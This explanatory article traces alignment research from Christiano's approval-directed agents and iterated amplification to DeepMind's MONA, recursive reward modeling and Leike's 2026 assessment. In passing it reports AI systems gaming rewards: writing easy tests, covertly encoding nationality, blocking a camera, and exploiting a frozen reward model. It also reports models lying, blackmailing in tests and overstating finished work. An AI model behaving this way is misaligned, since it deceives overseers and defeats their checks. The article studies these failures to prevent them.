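Christiano used this system as a benchmark. A safe AI has to be nearly as capable, because the further it falls behind, the more pressure there will be to use the unsafe one. Shah thought this benchmark was a really good idea. He often felt that the hard part of alignment was strategic, since a safe design is no help if the people who build powerful AI don't use it.

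In AN #34 Shah covered Christiano's case for working on *prosaic AI*, meaning very capable AI built from known methods without any new insight into intelligence. Researchers know roughly what such a system would look like, so they can start work on aligning it. If it arrives, it may arrive soon, when there is little time to prepare. The main counterargument is that nobody can align an AI without a deep understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it was unreasonable to be confident of this, and that strong evidence for it would be valuable because it would give people a reason to coordinate on not building the most powerful systems. Shah agreed "quite strongly" and had nothing to add. Their main point has held up, since today's leading AI systems are large neural networks trained with descendants of the methods Christiano had in mind.

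### Approval in place of goals

The benchmark system chooses actions for their results. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano instead proposed an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating.

Arthur can't make better decisions than Hugh's considered judgment allows. As Shah put it, if you always play the chess move that Hugh most approves of, you will probably still lose to Garry Kasparov. But Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to rate every action himself and can oversee many Arthurs. Arthur can also make a choice in a fraction of a second by predicting how Hugh would rate it after hours of thought.

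Christiano's main argument was that mistakes would do less damage. If programmers give an agent a slightly wrong goal, it has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. But if Hugh feels apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does a lazy job, and Hugh will probably notice. The designers also don't have to settle on a permanent goal or decision theory, because Arthur can change any part of his design if Hugh approves.

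How Hugh rates actions matters a great deal. Suppose Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance it will collapse and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the better action 1 and the other 0, Arthur expects crossing to score 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. Staying off the bridge scores 1 only if the bridge would have collapsed, so its expected score is 0.01. Arthur therefore drives across, accepting a 1% chance of death to save a little time.

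Christiano gave two remedies and thought Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can rate actions by what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing scores well only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes, giving a fatal crossing a very low score and excessive caution only a small penalty (0.005 in the table).

| Hugh's rule | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for staying off | Arthur's choice |
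|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is actually best, 0 for the other | 0.99 | 0.01 | Cross |
| 1 for the best action given what Arthur knows, 0 for the other | 0 | 1 | Stay off |
| 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse, 0.995 for staying off | 0.99 | 0.995 | Stay off |

Christiano had three big concerns about the idea. He was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be about as useful as goal-directed ones, and that people could define approval by giving examples. He was less sure whether anyone could build a capable approval-directed agent without goal-directed behavior appearing inside it, and thought this was probably the most important question to follow up. Arthur might pursue goals internally to predict Hugh's ratings, which would bring back the original problem.

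### Bootstrapping, and humans consulting humans

An overseer no smarter than Hugh can't supervise an AI much smarter than Hugh. Christiano's answer is *bootstrapping*. Hugh consults Arthur while rating Arthur's actions, which makes him a better judge than he would be alone. The better ratings produce a more capable Arthur, who is then a better assistant.

If Hugh's answer depends on Arthur's, and Arthur's depends on what Hugh would say, the chain never ends. Christiano named the idealized version *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH". HCH answers a question exactly as Hugh would if he could ask HCH further questions. For example, to decide whether a long contract is fair, Hugh could ask about each clause separately. A copy of Hugh would answer each question, and could ask further copies about the legal terms. Christiano offered HCH as one possible definition of a person's enlightened judgment.

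Shah liked the recursive structure and thought it was probably easier to analyze formally than bootstrapping, because it has no separate AI. But he thought the interaction in bootstrapping was quite important for getting good outcomes. It seemed "way easier" to him to control an AI if people could keep giving it feedback.

### The loop itself

AN #35 summarized an explanation of the full scheme by Ajeya Cotra. Each round has two steps.

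1. *Amplification*: a person uses many copies of the current AI to work on a question, splitting it into parts and combining the answers. The group is slow and expensive but more capable than one copy.
2. *Distillation*: developers train a new, fast AI to reproduce the group's answers. It replaces the old AI in the next round.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, has a similar loop. Its neural network immediately produces promising moves for a position. A search program then uses the network to explore thousands of possible continuations and finds a better move than the network's first guess, which corresponds to amplification. Training the network to predict the result of the search corresponds to distillation. The big difference is that iterated amplification has no external score like the result of a Go game, so it depends entirely on the person's judgment in combining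 the answers.

The loop is attractive because it might avoid a familiar tradeoff. An AI that imitates people is fairly safe but no better than they are, while an AI that searches freely for good results may find something its designers never imagined and wouldn't want. In the loop, each new AI only imitates a group that includes a human, but the group keeps getting more capable. For this to work, both steps have to preserve alignment, and splitting questions up has to be enough to reach any level of ability. The method also has to be competitive on cost. The finished AI should cost about as much to run as any other, but it could cost much more to train. AN #35 also noted that one detailed version worked only for AIs that learn without a world model, whereas the benchmark in AN #33 has a world model.

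Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei had published a first test in October 2018, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They used five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. In another, a rule sends each of 64 numbers to some other number, and the AI has to work out where a given number ends up after up to 64 applications of the rule. Eight applications are four followed by another four, so a hard question splits into two easier ones. The AI learned to solve all five problems without ever seeing a correct answer to the hard questions, and it learned at most modestly slower than a similar AI that trained on correct answers. This showed that the training loop could remain stable. But a simple program did the splitting instead of a person, and the problems were all already known to split neatly, so the experiment provides little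 evidence about whether people can break down a question about law or politics in the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that the pieces could fit together. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (March 2018), he complained that the proposal had many free variables. Whenever he raised a difficulty, Christiano's reply would deal with part of it in a way that Yudkowsky thought made other difficulties worse. He saw no single concrete setup in which the whole scheme worked. The October experiment does not resolve his objection, because its problems were too simple for the parts to conflict.

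### Why Shah favored it

Shah's main argument appeared in a long comment under Christiano's definition of alignment, which AN #33 "strongly" encouraged readers to look at. Shah called one way of dividing the problem *definition-optimization*: you define the behavior you want, then work out how to optimize for it. He read Christiano as proposing a different split, *motivation-competence*, in which you first build an AI that is trying to help and then make it good at helping.

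Shah preferred the second split partly because he thought it put nearly all the urgent difficulty into motivation, since an AI that is trying to help could still make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction. He also thought people can clearly solve the motivation problem, because he could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, whereas nobody knows how to write down the best behavior for achieving someone else's goals.

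He also expected errors in an AI's motives to do less harm than errors in a definition of what it should optimize. By Goodhart's law, a slightly wrong definition can have terrible results when an AI optimizes it hard. An AI with slightly wrong motives might still want people to correct it, and so improve over time. Finally, years of modeling AIs as maximizers of expected utility had produced mostly negative results, and that model leaves little room for an AI and a person to keep talking to each other.

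The posts on approval gave Shah another reason to favour Iterated Amplification. If you give an AI a goal, you need an extremely intelligent overseer to be sure the goal is exactly right. An overseer who approves individual actions may need to be only slightly smarter than the AI, because they can catch each mistake as it happens. People could then start with a weak AI and improve it and the overseer together. Shah noted the important assumption that the AI couldn't know anything relevant that was hidden from the overseer.

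Shah acknowledged that the split was informal and imprecise, that hardly anyone had worked on it, and that it might turn out to be intractable. He added that many researchers would say any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like a utility maximizer anyway, so its designers will face the old problems whichever split they use. Shah didn't find this convincing and argued against it in later posts of *Value Learning*.

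### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, thought the split was useful but that Shah and Christiano had misclassified some urgent problems. An AI that sincerely wants to help could still damage people's values by giving them power faster than their moral thinking can adapt, inventing entertainment they can't resist, or persuading them with philosophical arguments that are compelling but wrong. He thought that calling these competence problems made them sound less urgent.

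Shah replied that a well-motivated AI should realize that it ought to help people understand their values, and should avoid drastic, irreversible actions in the meantime. Dai asked how the AI would know which actions were drastic before it knew what people valued. Shah compared it to an employee, who usually has a good sense of when to ask the manager first. This didn't reassure Dai, because the manager would be a human, and he thought of humans as something like badly designed software full of security holes. He thought even asking a person about an unfamiliar option could do harm. Shah suggested gradually expanding what AIs do, so that people have time to think.

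Shah eventually said that they had been discussing different problems, since he had meant getting AIs to do what people want while Dai had meant making the future go well. He hoped that people would solve Dai's problems mostly by coordinating. Dai asked why they couldn't then also coordinate to delay AI until someone had solved motivation. Shah answered that it is easier to agree on rules for a future technology than to stop something already under way, but he presented this as a reason he had found for an intuition he already had. His answer is weak, since the agreements Dai was asking about would also have to restrain AI developers who were already competing. Shah accepted that it would be better to use the split without implying that only one side was urgent, and Christiano regretted that his post had suggested this.

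Dai later raised a more technical objection. He asked whether it would be a failure of motivation or of competence if a perfect imitation of a kind human asked a superintelligent question-answering machine a careless question and the answer destroyed the world. Shah said that the imitation was well motivated but not competent enough, and that he wouldn't apply the split to the combined system, which has no single motivation. Dai pointed out that HCH is also a system of many parts, so by that reasoning the split wouldn't apply to iterated amplification either. Christiano disagreed with Shah. He thought that one can ask what a system of many agents is trying to do, and that this one is not aligned in situations where the human would ask such a question. His answer lets the split apply to systems of many agents, but it makes alignment depend on whether the human is careful enough, which sounds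 a lot like competence.

### Approval at Google DeepMind

By January 2025, Shah was working on similar ideas with much larger models. That month, he and colleagues including Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and David Lindner published a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for an early action if it leads to reward later, so it can learn a multi-step plan that earns reward in a way nobody intended. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit for later reward. Instead, an overseer judges how useful each action looks for the future, and the agent learns to take the action that scores best right now, much as Arthur did.

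The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, even when the program was wrong. In the second, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them, and the reward favored decisions biased by nationality. The summary was supposed to leave nationality out, but ordinary training taught the model to include it covertly. The third was a simple grid world where an agent could block a security camera and then collect more reward than it was supposed to. MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three.

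MONA has the drawback that Shah described in 2018, using Kasparov as an example. An agent that needs approval for every step won't learn a brilliant plan if the overseer can't see the point of the plan's first move. MONA also doesn't prevent a single action from fooling the overseer, so it still needs a good overseer.

That is the purpose of *amplified oversight*, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, made part of Google DeepMind's plan for very capable AI. The aim is for people, with help from AI, to judge an AI's output as well as they could if they understood all of its reasons for producing it. One way to do this is debate, in which a second AI points out flaws in the first one's answer. This addresses the assumption Shah had noted in 2018, that nothing relevant is hidden from the overseer. The plan also has a second line of defense,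 including monitoring and restrictions on access, to limit the harm if training produces a misaligned AI anyway.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied a version of bootstrapping in which a weaker trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. At that gap, the stronger of two chess players would expect to score about 91%. The estimated success rates were 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. Christiano's scheme gives the overseer more help than this, since a human can consult many copies of an AI that is nearly as capable as the one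 under review. Even so, a failure rate of roughly half in the best of the four games is far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe with one bad action.

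## What did the newsletter say about learning human values, and why did Shah doubt DeepMind's plan?

Shah compiled *Value Learning*, the launch sequence on inferring what people want, partly from existing posts by other people. The November 2018 posts dealt with *ambitious value learning*, the most demanding version of the task, which aims for a utility function that an AI could safely maximize without limit. Shah wanted to show that this is hard and probably the wrong target. Later that month the newsletter highlighted two projects with the more modest goal of learning a reward function for one task at a time.

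### Why behavior doesn't reveal values

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah assumed unlimited data, unlimited computing power and an AI that maximizes perfectly, which leaves only the problem of defining the behavior people want. In the next post, Christiano supposed that researchers also know a person's complete policy, covering every possible life experience. They would still struggle to derive a utility function from it. If they assume the person always chooses perfectly, an AI that maximizes the resulting function will copy the person, mistakes included. To do better, the AI has to know which choices were mistakes. Researchers usually fix bad predictions by making the model more accurate, but the most accurate possible model of a person would only imitate that person.

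Stuart Armstrong put this into symbols in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. A reward function, R, represents what the person wants. A *planner*, p, turns those wants into choices and includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. The person's policy is then π = p(R). An observer who knows π wants to recover R, but many pairs of p and R give the same π.

Suppose Ann can have cake or salad and always takes the cake. Here are three explanations of her behavior.

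| Planner p | Reward R | Ann's choice, p(R) | What an AI maximizing R would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | Cake 1, salad 0 | Cake | Cake |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | Cake −1, salad 0 | Cake | Salad |
| Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Cake 0, salad 0 | Cake | Either |

All three pairs predict Ann's behavior perfectly, so watching her for longer can't tell them apart. Behavior alone can't rule out any reward R, because a planner that ignores R is compatible with every R. One commenter had suggested that it must rule some out, in a discussion of the argument under *Humans have no values*. Preferring simple explanations barely helps either, because adding a couple of minus signs to a program for the first pair turns it into the second, and the third may be simpler than both.

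Knowing how the agent works inside may not be enough to determine what it values. Armstrong imagined a machine whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press another button until the outsider presses the switch again. The machine could like the first button and suffer interference from the switch, like the second and need the switch to free it, or want whichever button the switch currently selects.

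Armstrong's result is that a learner can't infer people's values from their behavior alone and also needs assumptions about the mistakes people make. This is a narrower claim than his title suggests. People make such assumptions about each other every day, and often agree on them. Shah later tried to learn people's biases and goals at the same time, and discussed that work in an interview with Daniel Filan (2020).

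AN #32 summarized two posts in which Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned that roughly correct assumptions can still fail badly. A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Embedded agents face the same trouble in the grain-of-truth problem. When researchers fit a misspecified model, its hidden quantities can end up accounting for whatever the rest of the model can't explain, and collecting more data doesn't fix this. For example, if a model of human behavior leaves out learning, a person's steady improvement may show up as a taste for variety.

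Steinhardt and Evans described three ways to misread a person. An observer who mistakes a reflex for a choice will conclude that someone who accidentally hits a bystander dislikes the bystander. An observer who sees someone walk to a closed café, and assumes the person knew it was closed, will infer that the person loves walking. And an observer who watches a student study all day may conclude that the student likes studying, when the student wants a good grade. The theory that the student likes studying might predict the student's behavior with 99% accuracy, but an AI assistant acting on this theory would keep arranging study sessions after the exams were over. The longer people's plans are, the less a mistake about their goals affects short-term predictions. Steinhardt suggested requiring good predictions across many different situations, which for the student would include vacations.

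### Two kinds of advice in Atari

AN #33's highlight was *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and colleagues, who wanted an agent to learn nine video games without seeing the score. The agent began by imitating recordings of expert play. People then compared short clips of the agent's play, and a reward model learned from their choices and from the recordings. Meanwhile, the agent kept training to get more of the reward the model predicted.

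Learning from such comparisons usually means training a model to predict people's choices from the difference in reward between clips. If the model gives clip A a total reward of a and clip B a total of b, it predicts a probability of eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ) that a person will prefer A. That is 50% when the totals are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match people's choices.

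The combined method beat an agent that only imitated in seven of the nine games, and it was better than humans in two. The reward model tracked the real score well in games such as *Beamrider* and *Q\*bert*, but poorly in *Breakout* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers also froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The predicted reward rose while the actual score plummeted, because the agent had found ways to get high predicted rewards without playing well, and no new human feedback corrected this.

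In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah was excited that the work combined demonstrations with people's preferences, but he highlighted what happened when the two conflicted. The method tended to follow the demonstrations, so it did badly in the racing game *Enduro*, where the preferences were the better guide. This surprised him, since people are probably more reliable at comparing clips than at playing. He guessed that the demonstrations needed extra weight for the agent to learn quickly, and suggested using them as much as possible but following the preferences whenever the two disagreed.

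Another post in the same issue was about conflicts within one person, who may want something without liking or approving of it. Its three authors proposed formulas for combining the different preferences. Shah doubted that anyone would use a fixed formula, and preferred an AI that showed people the conflict and asked them how to resolve it.

### DeepMind's plan

A week later, AN #34 highlighted *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed extending this kind of training to tasks far harder than Atari. They aimed to make one agent behave as one user intends. They deliberately left aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them, and warned that success was not guaranteed.

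The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, since most people understand each other and neural networks are good at learning fuzzy concepts from examples. The second is that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues gave yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. They thought that also asking for an explanation would usually make checking easier than answering.

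As in the Atari work, the basic loop trains the reward model and the agent together. The reward model captures what to achieve, and the agent learns a policy for achieving it.

People can't judge every result unaided, though. A result may be machine code, or its effects may take years to appear. *Recursive reward modeling* deals with this by training simpler agents to help the user judge. Suppose someone wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so the user first trains assistants to summarize the plot, follow the characters' development, check the grammar and assess the prose. Each assistant has an easier job than writing a novel, and the user can train it by ordinary reward modeling. The user can then score whole novels using the assistants' reports. In general, agent k − 1 helps the user train agent k.

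The user has to divide up the judging without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the ending makes sense, the novelist has no reason to write a sensible one. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose the division and another look for gaps. They left open whether small mistakes by the assistants would grow into large ones further up.

They also listed five challenges and matched ten remedies to them. The table gives the main ones.

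| Challenge | What could go wrong | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People can't afford to label enough examples | Learn from existing video and text; accept feedback in plain language; ask about cases where the model is unsure |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model is wrong in situations unlike its training | Keep collecting feedback as the agent learns; have the agent defer to people when the model is unsure |
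| Reward hacking | The agent exploits errors in the reward model or tampers with it | Keep collecting feedback; train other agents to look for loopholes |
| Unacceptable outcomes | One mistake is too costly to learn from | Give feedback on imagined events; have the agent plan ahead; block some actions outright |
| Reward-result gap | The reward is right but the agent learns the wrong behavior | Train on deliberately difficult cases; improve how the models generalize |

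Some of these remedies were already practical, while others were little more than research topics. Leike and colleagues estimated that labeling every feature-length film in a large database, about 500,000 hours, would cost roughly $50 million if labeling took ten times as long as watching and labelers earned $10 an hour. They also called reward hacking possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

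### Four doubts, and what happened

Shah was "a bit less optimistic" about recursive reward modeling than about its rivals, partly because it seemed less recursive. In iterated amplification, a person who wants to know how many pineapples there are in Denmark asks how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year, and how long shops store them. These are questions too, so the same system can answer them and split them again. Shah pictured debate as following a single path through the same tree of arguments, with a person judging that path. In recursive reward modeling, though, summarizing a plot is a different kind of task from writing a novel, so an agent's skill at one may not carry over to the other.

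Leike and colleagues still classed their scheme as iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation. They thought that copying an expert's reasoning might produce agents that people could more easily understand and trust, but that it might take more resources than having people judge results. Debate instead assumes that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a lie.

Language models have made Shah's distinction matter less, because the same model can write a story, summarize it and criticize it. In 2022 William Saunders, Leike and others at OpenAI trained a model to criticize summaries, and people who read its criticisms found about 50% more flaws. By 2026, Anthropic was routinely using one AI to tempt another into misbehaving and a third to judge the result. These methods still mostly provide a single level of assistance, on work that people can read for themselves.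 Leike said in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that nobody really knew how well the proposals for supervising harder work performed.

Shah also objected that the plan needs results to come quickly. An agent that teaches children math might need months to produce anything a user could judge, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts. Of his doubts, this one has held up best. Reward models had their main success in chatbots, where a person can read an answer in about a minute. In 2022, OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on people's rankings of answers. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

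More recent successes also depend on fast results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce failures such as deception and flattery. An agent could test an idea with about 30 minutes of training on one chip and score it on public benchmarks. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these failures partly because they could measure success, unlike success at supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge. Long tasks are more troublesome. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) argues that AIs oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger or harder tasks.

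Shah's third doubt was about separating the reward from the policy. Leike and colleagues saw this as a major strength, but Shah called its value an open question. In earlier work, learned rewards had carried over to new situations somewhat better than learned policies, but rewards inferred by deep-learning versions of inverse reinforcement learning often hadn't carried over at all. He granted that having a policy pursue a separate reward might make some things easier to learn, and that people might find a statement of what to do easier to inspect than behavior, but he considered both advantages speculative. He was more confident of two practical advantages: any improvement in reinforcement learning would help immediately, and a reward function often needs far less human feedback than a policy does.

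Chatbot developers relied on both practical advantages, but the separation turned out to be optional. *Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2023 paper by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, introduced a method that trains a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Many developers adopted it. The separation also hasn't made inspection much easier, as had been hoped, because a chatbot's reward model is usually a large neural network too, and about as hard to understand as the chatbot.

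Shah's last objection was that reward functions are unintuitive for people to work with. He would rather tell an agent what he wanted in ordinary language, and he suspected he wouldn't want the agent's designers to turn his words into a reward function and optimize it. Leike and colleagues had proposed a similar translation, using a reward model that takes written instructions as input.

Developers have since begun to state values in ordinary language, but most still turn them into a reward. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, had an AI compare answers according to them, and trained a reward model on the comparisons. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues gave an AI judge a written checklist for each question and used its score as the reward. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) came closer to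 what Shah wanted. It describes training models to recall the text of their safety rules and reason about it before answering, though part of the training still used scores from a reward model that had access to the rules.

Shah was right about how people would want to state their wishes. The danger in translating those wishes into a checklist is Goodhart's law, because an agent can satisfy the checklist without doing what people meant. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) lists compliance with a written specification among the measures that improve as models become more capable, but adds that they are improving too slowly for the rising stakes.

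### Leike's view in 2026

Leike later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and then moved to Anthropic. In January 2026 he published *Alignment is not solved* in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Early in 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo, because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying. By the end of the year he was more optimistic than ever. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much better than models from six months earlier. Blackmail and similar behavior in tests had fallen to almost nothing after the company added some example answers, training prompts and artificial data for reward modeling.

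He called this alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce. Recursive reward modeling was meant for the hard part, where Leike reported little progress. His team had spent much of 2025 on supervising "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, but its methods hadn't helped and he didn't know why. His best guess was that the tasks the team had reliable labels for didn't benefit from reasoning.

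Leike now hopes to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over the work, so that people don't have to align a superintelligence directly. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the same strategy at OpenAI, with a four-year deadline. The 2018 paper had already used an AI that writes research papers as an example. The strategy still assumes that judging research is easier than doing it. Leike (2026) acknowledged in April that most alignment research isn't very clear-cut and takes "research taste" to evaluate.

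A reader of *Alignment is not solved* raised the further difficulty that copies of one model, or closely related models, will tend to make the same mistakes. Science corrects itself because different people make different ones. In 2018 Leike and colleagues suggested using groups of agents to keep errors from building up, but that works only if the agents' mistakes differ enough for one agent to catch another's.
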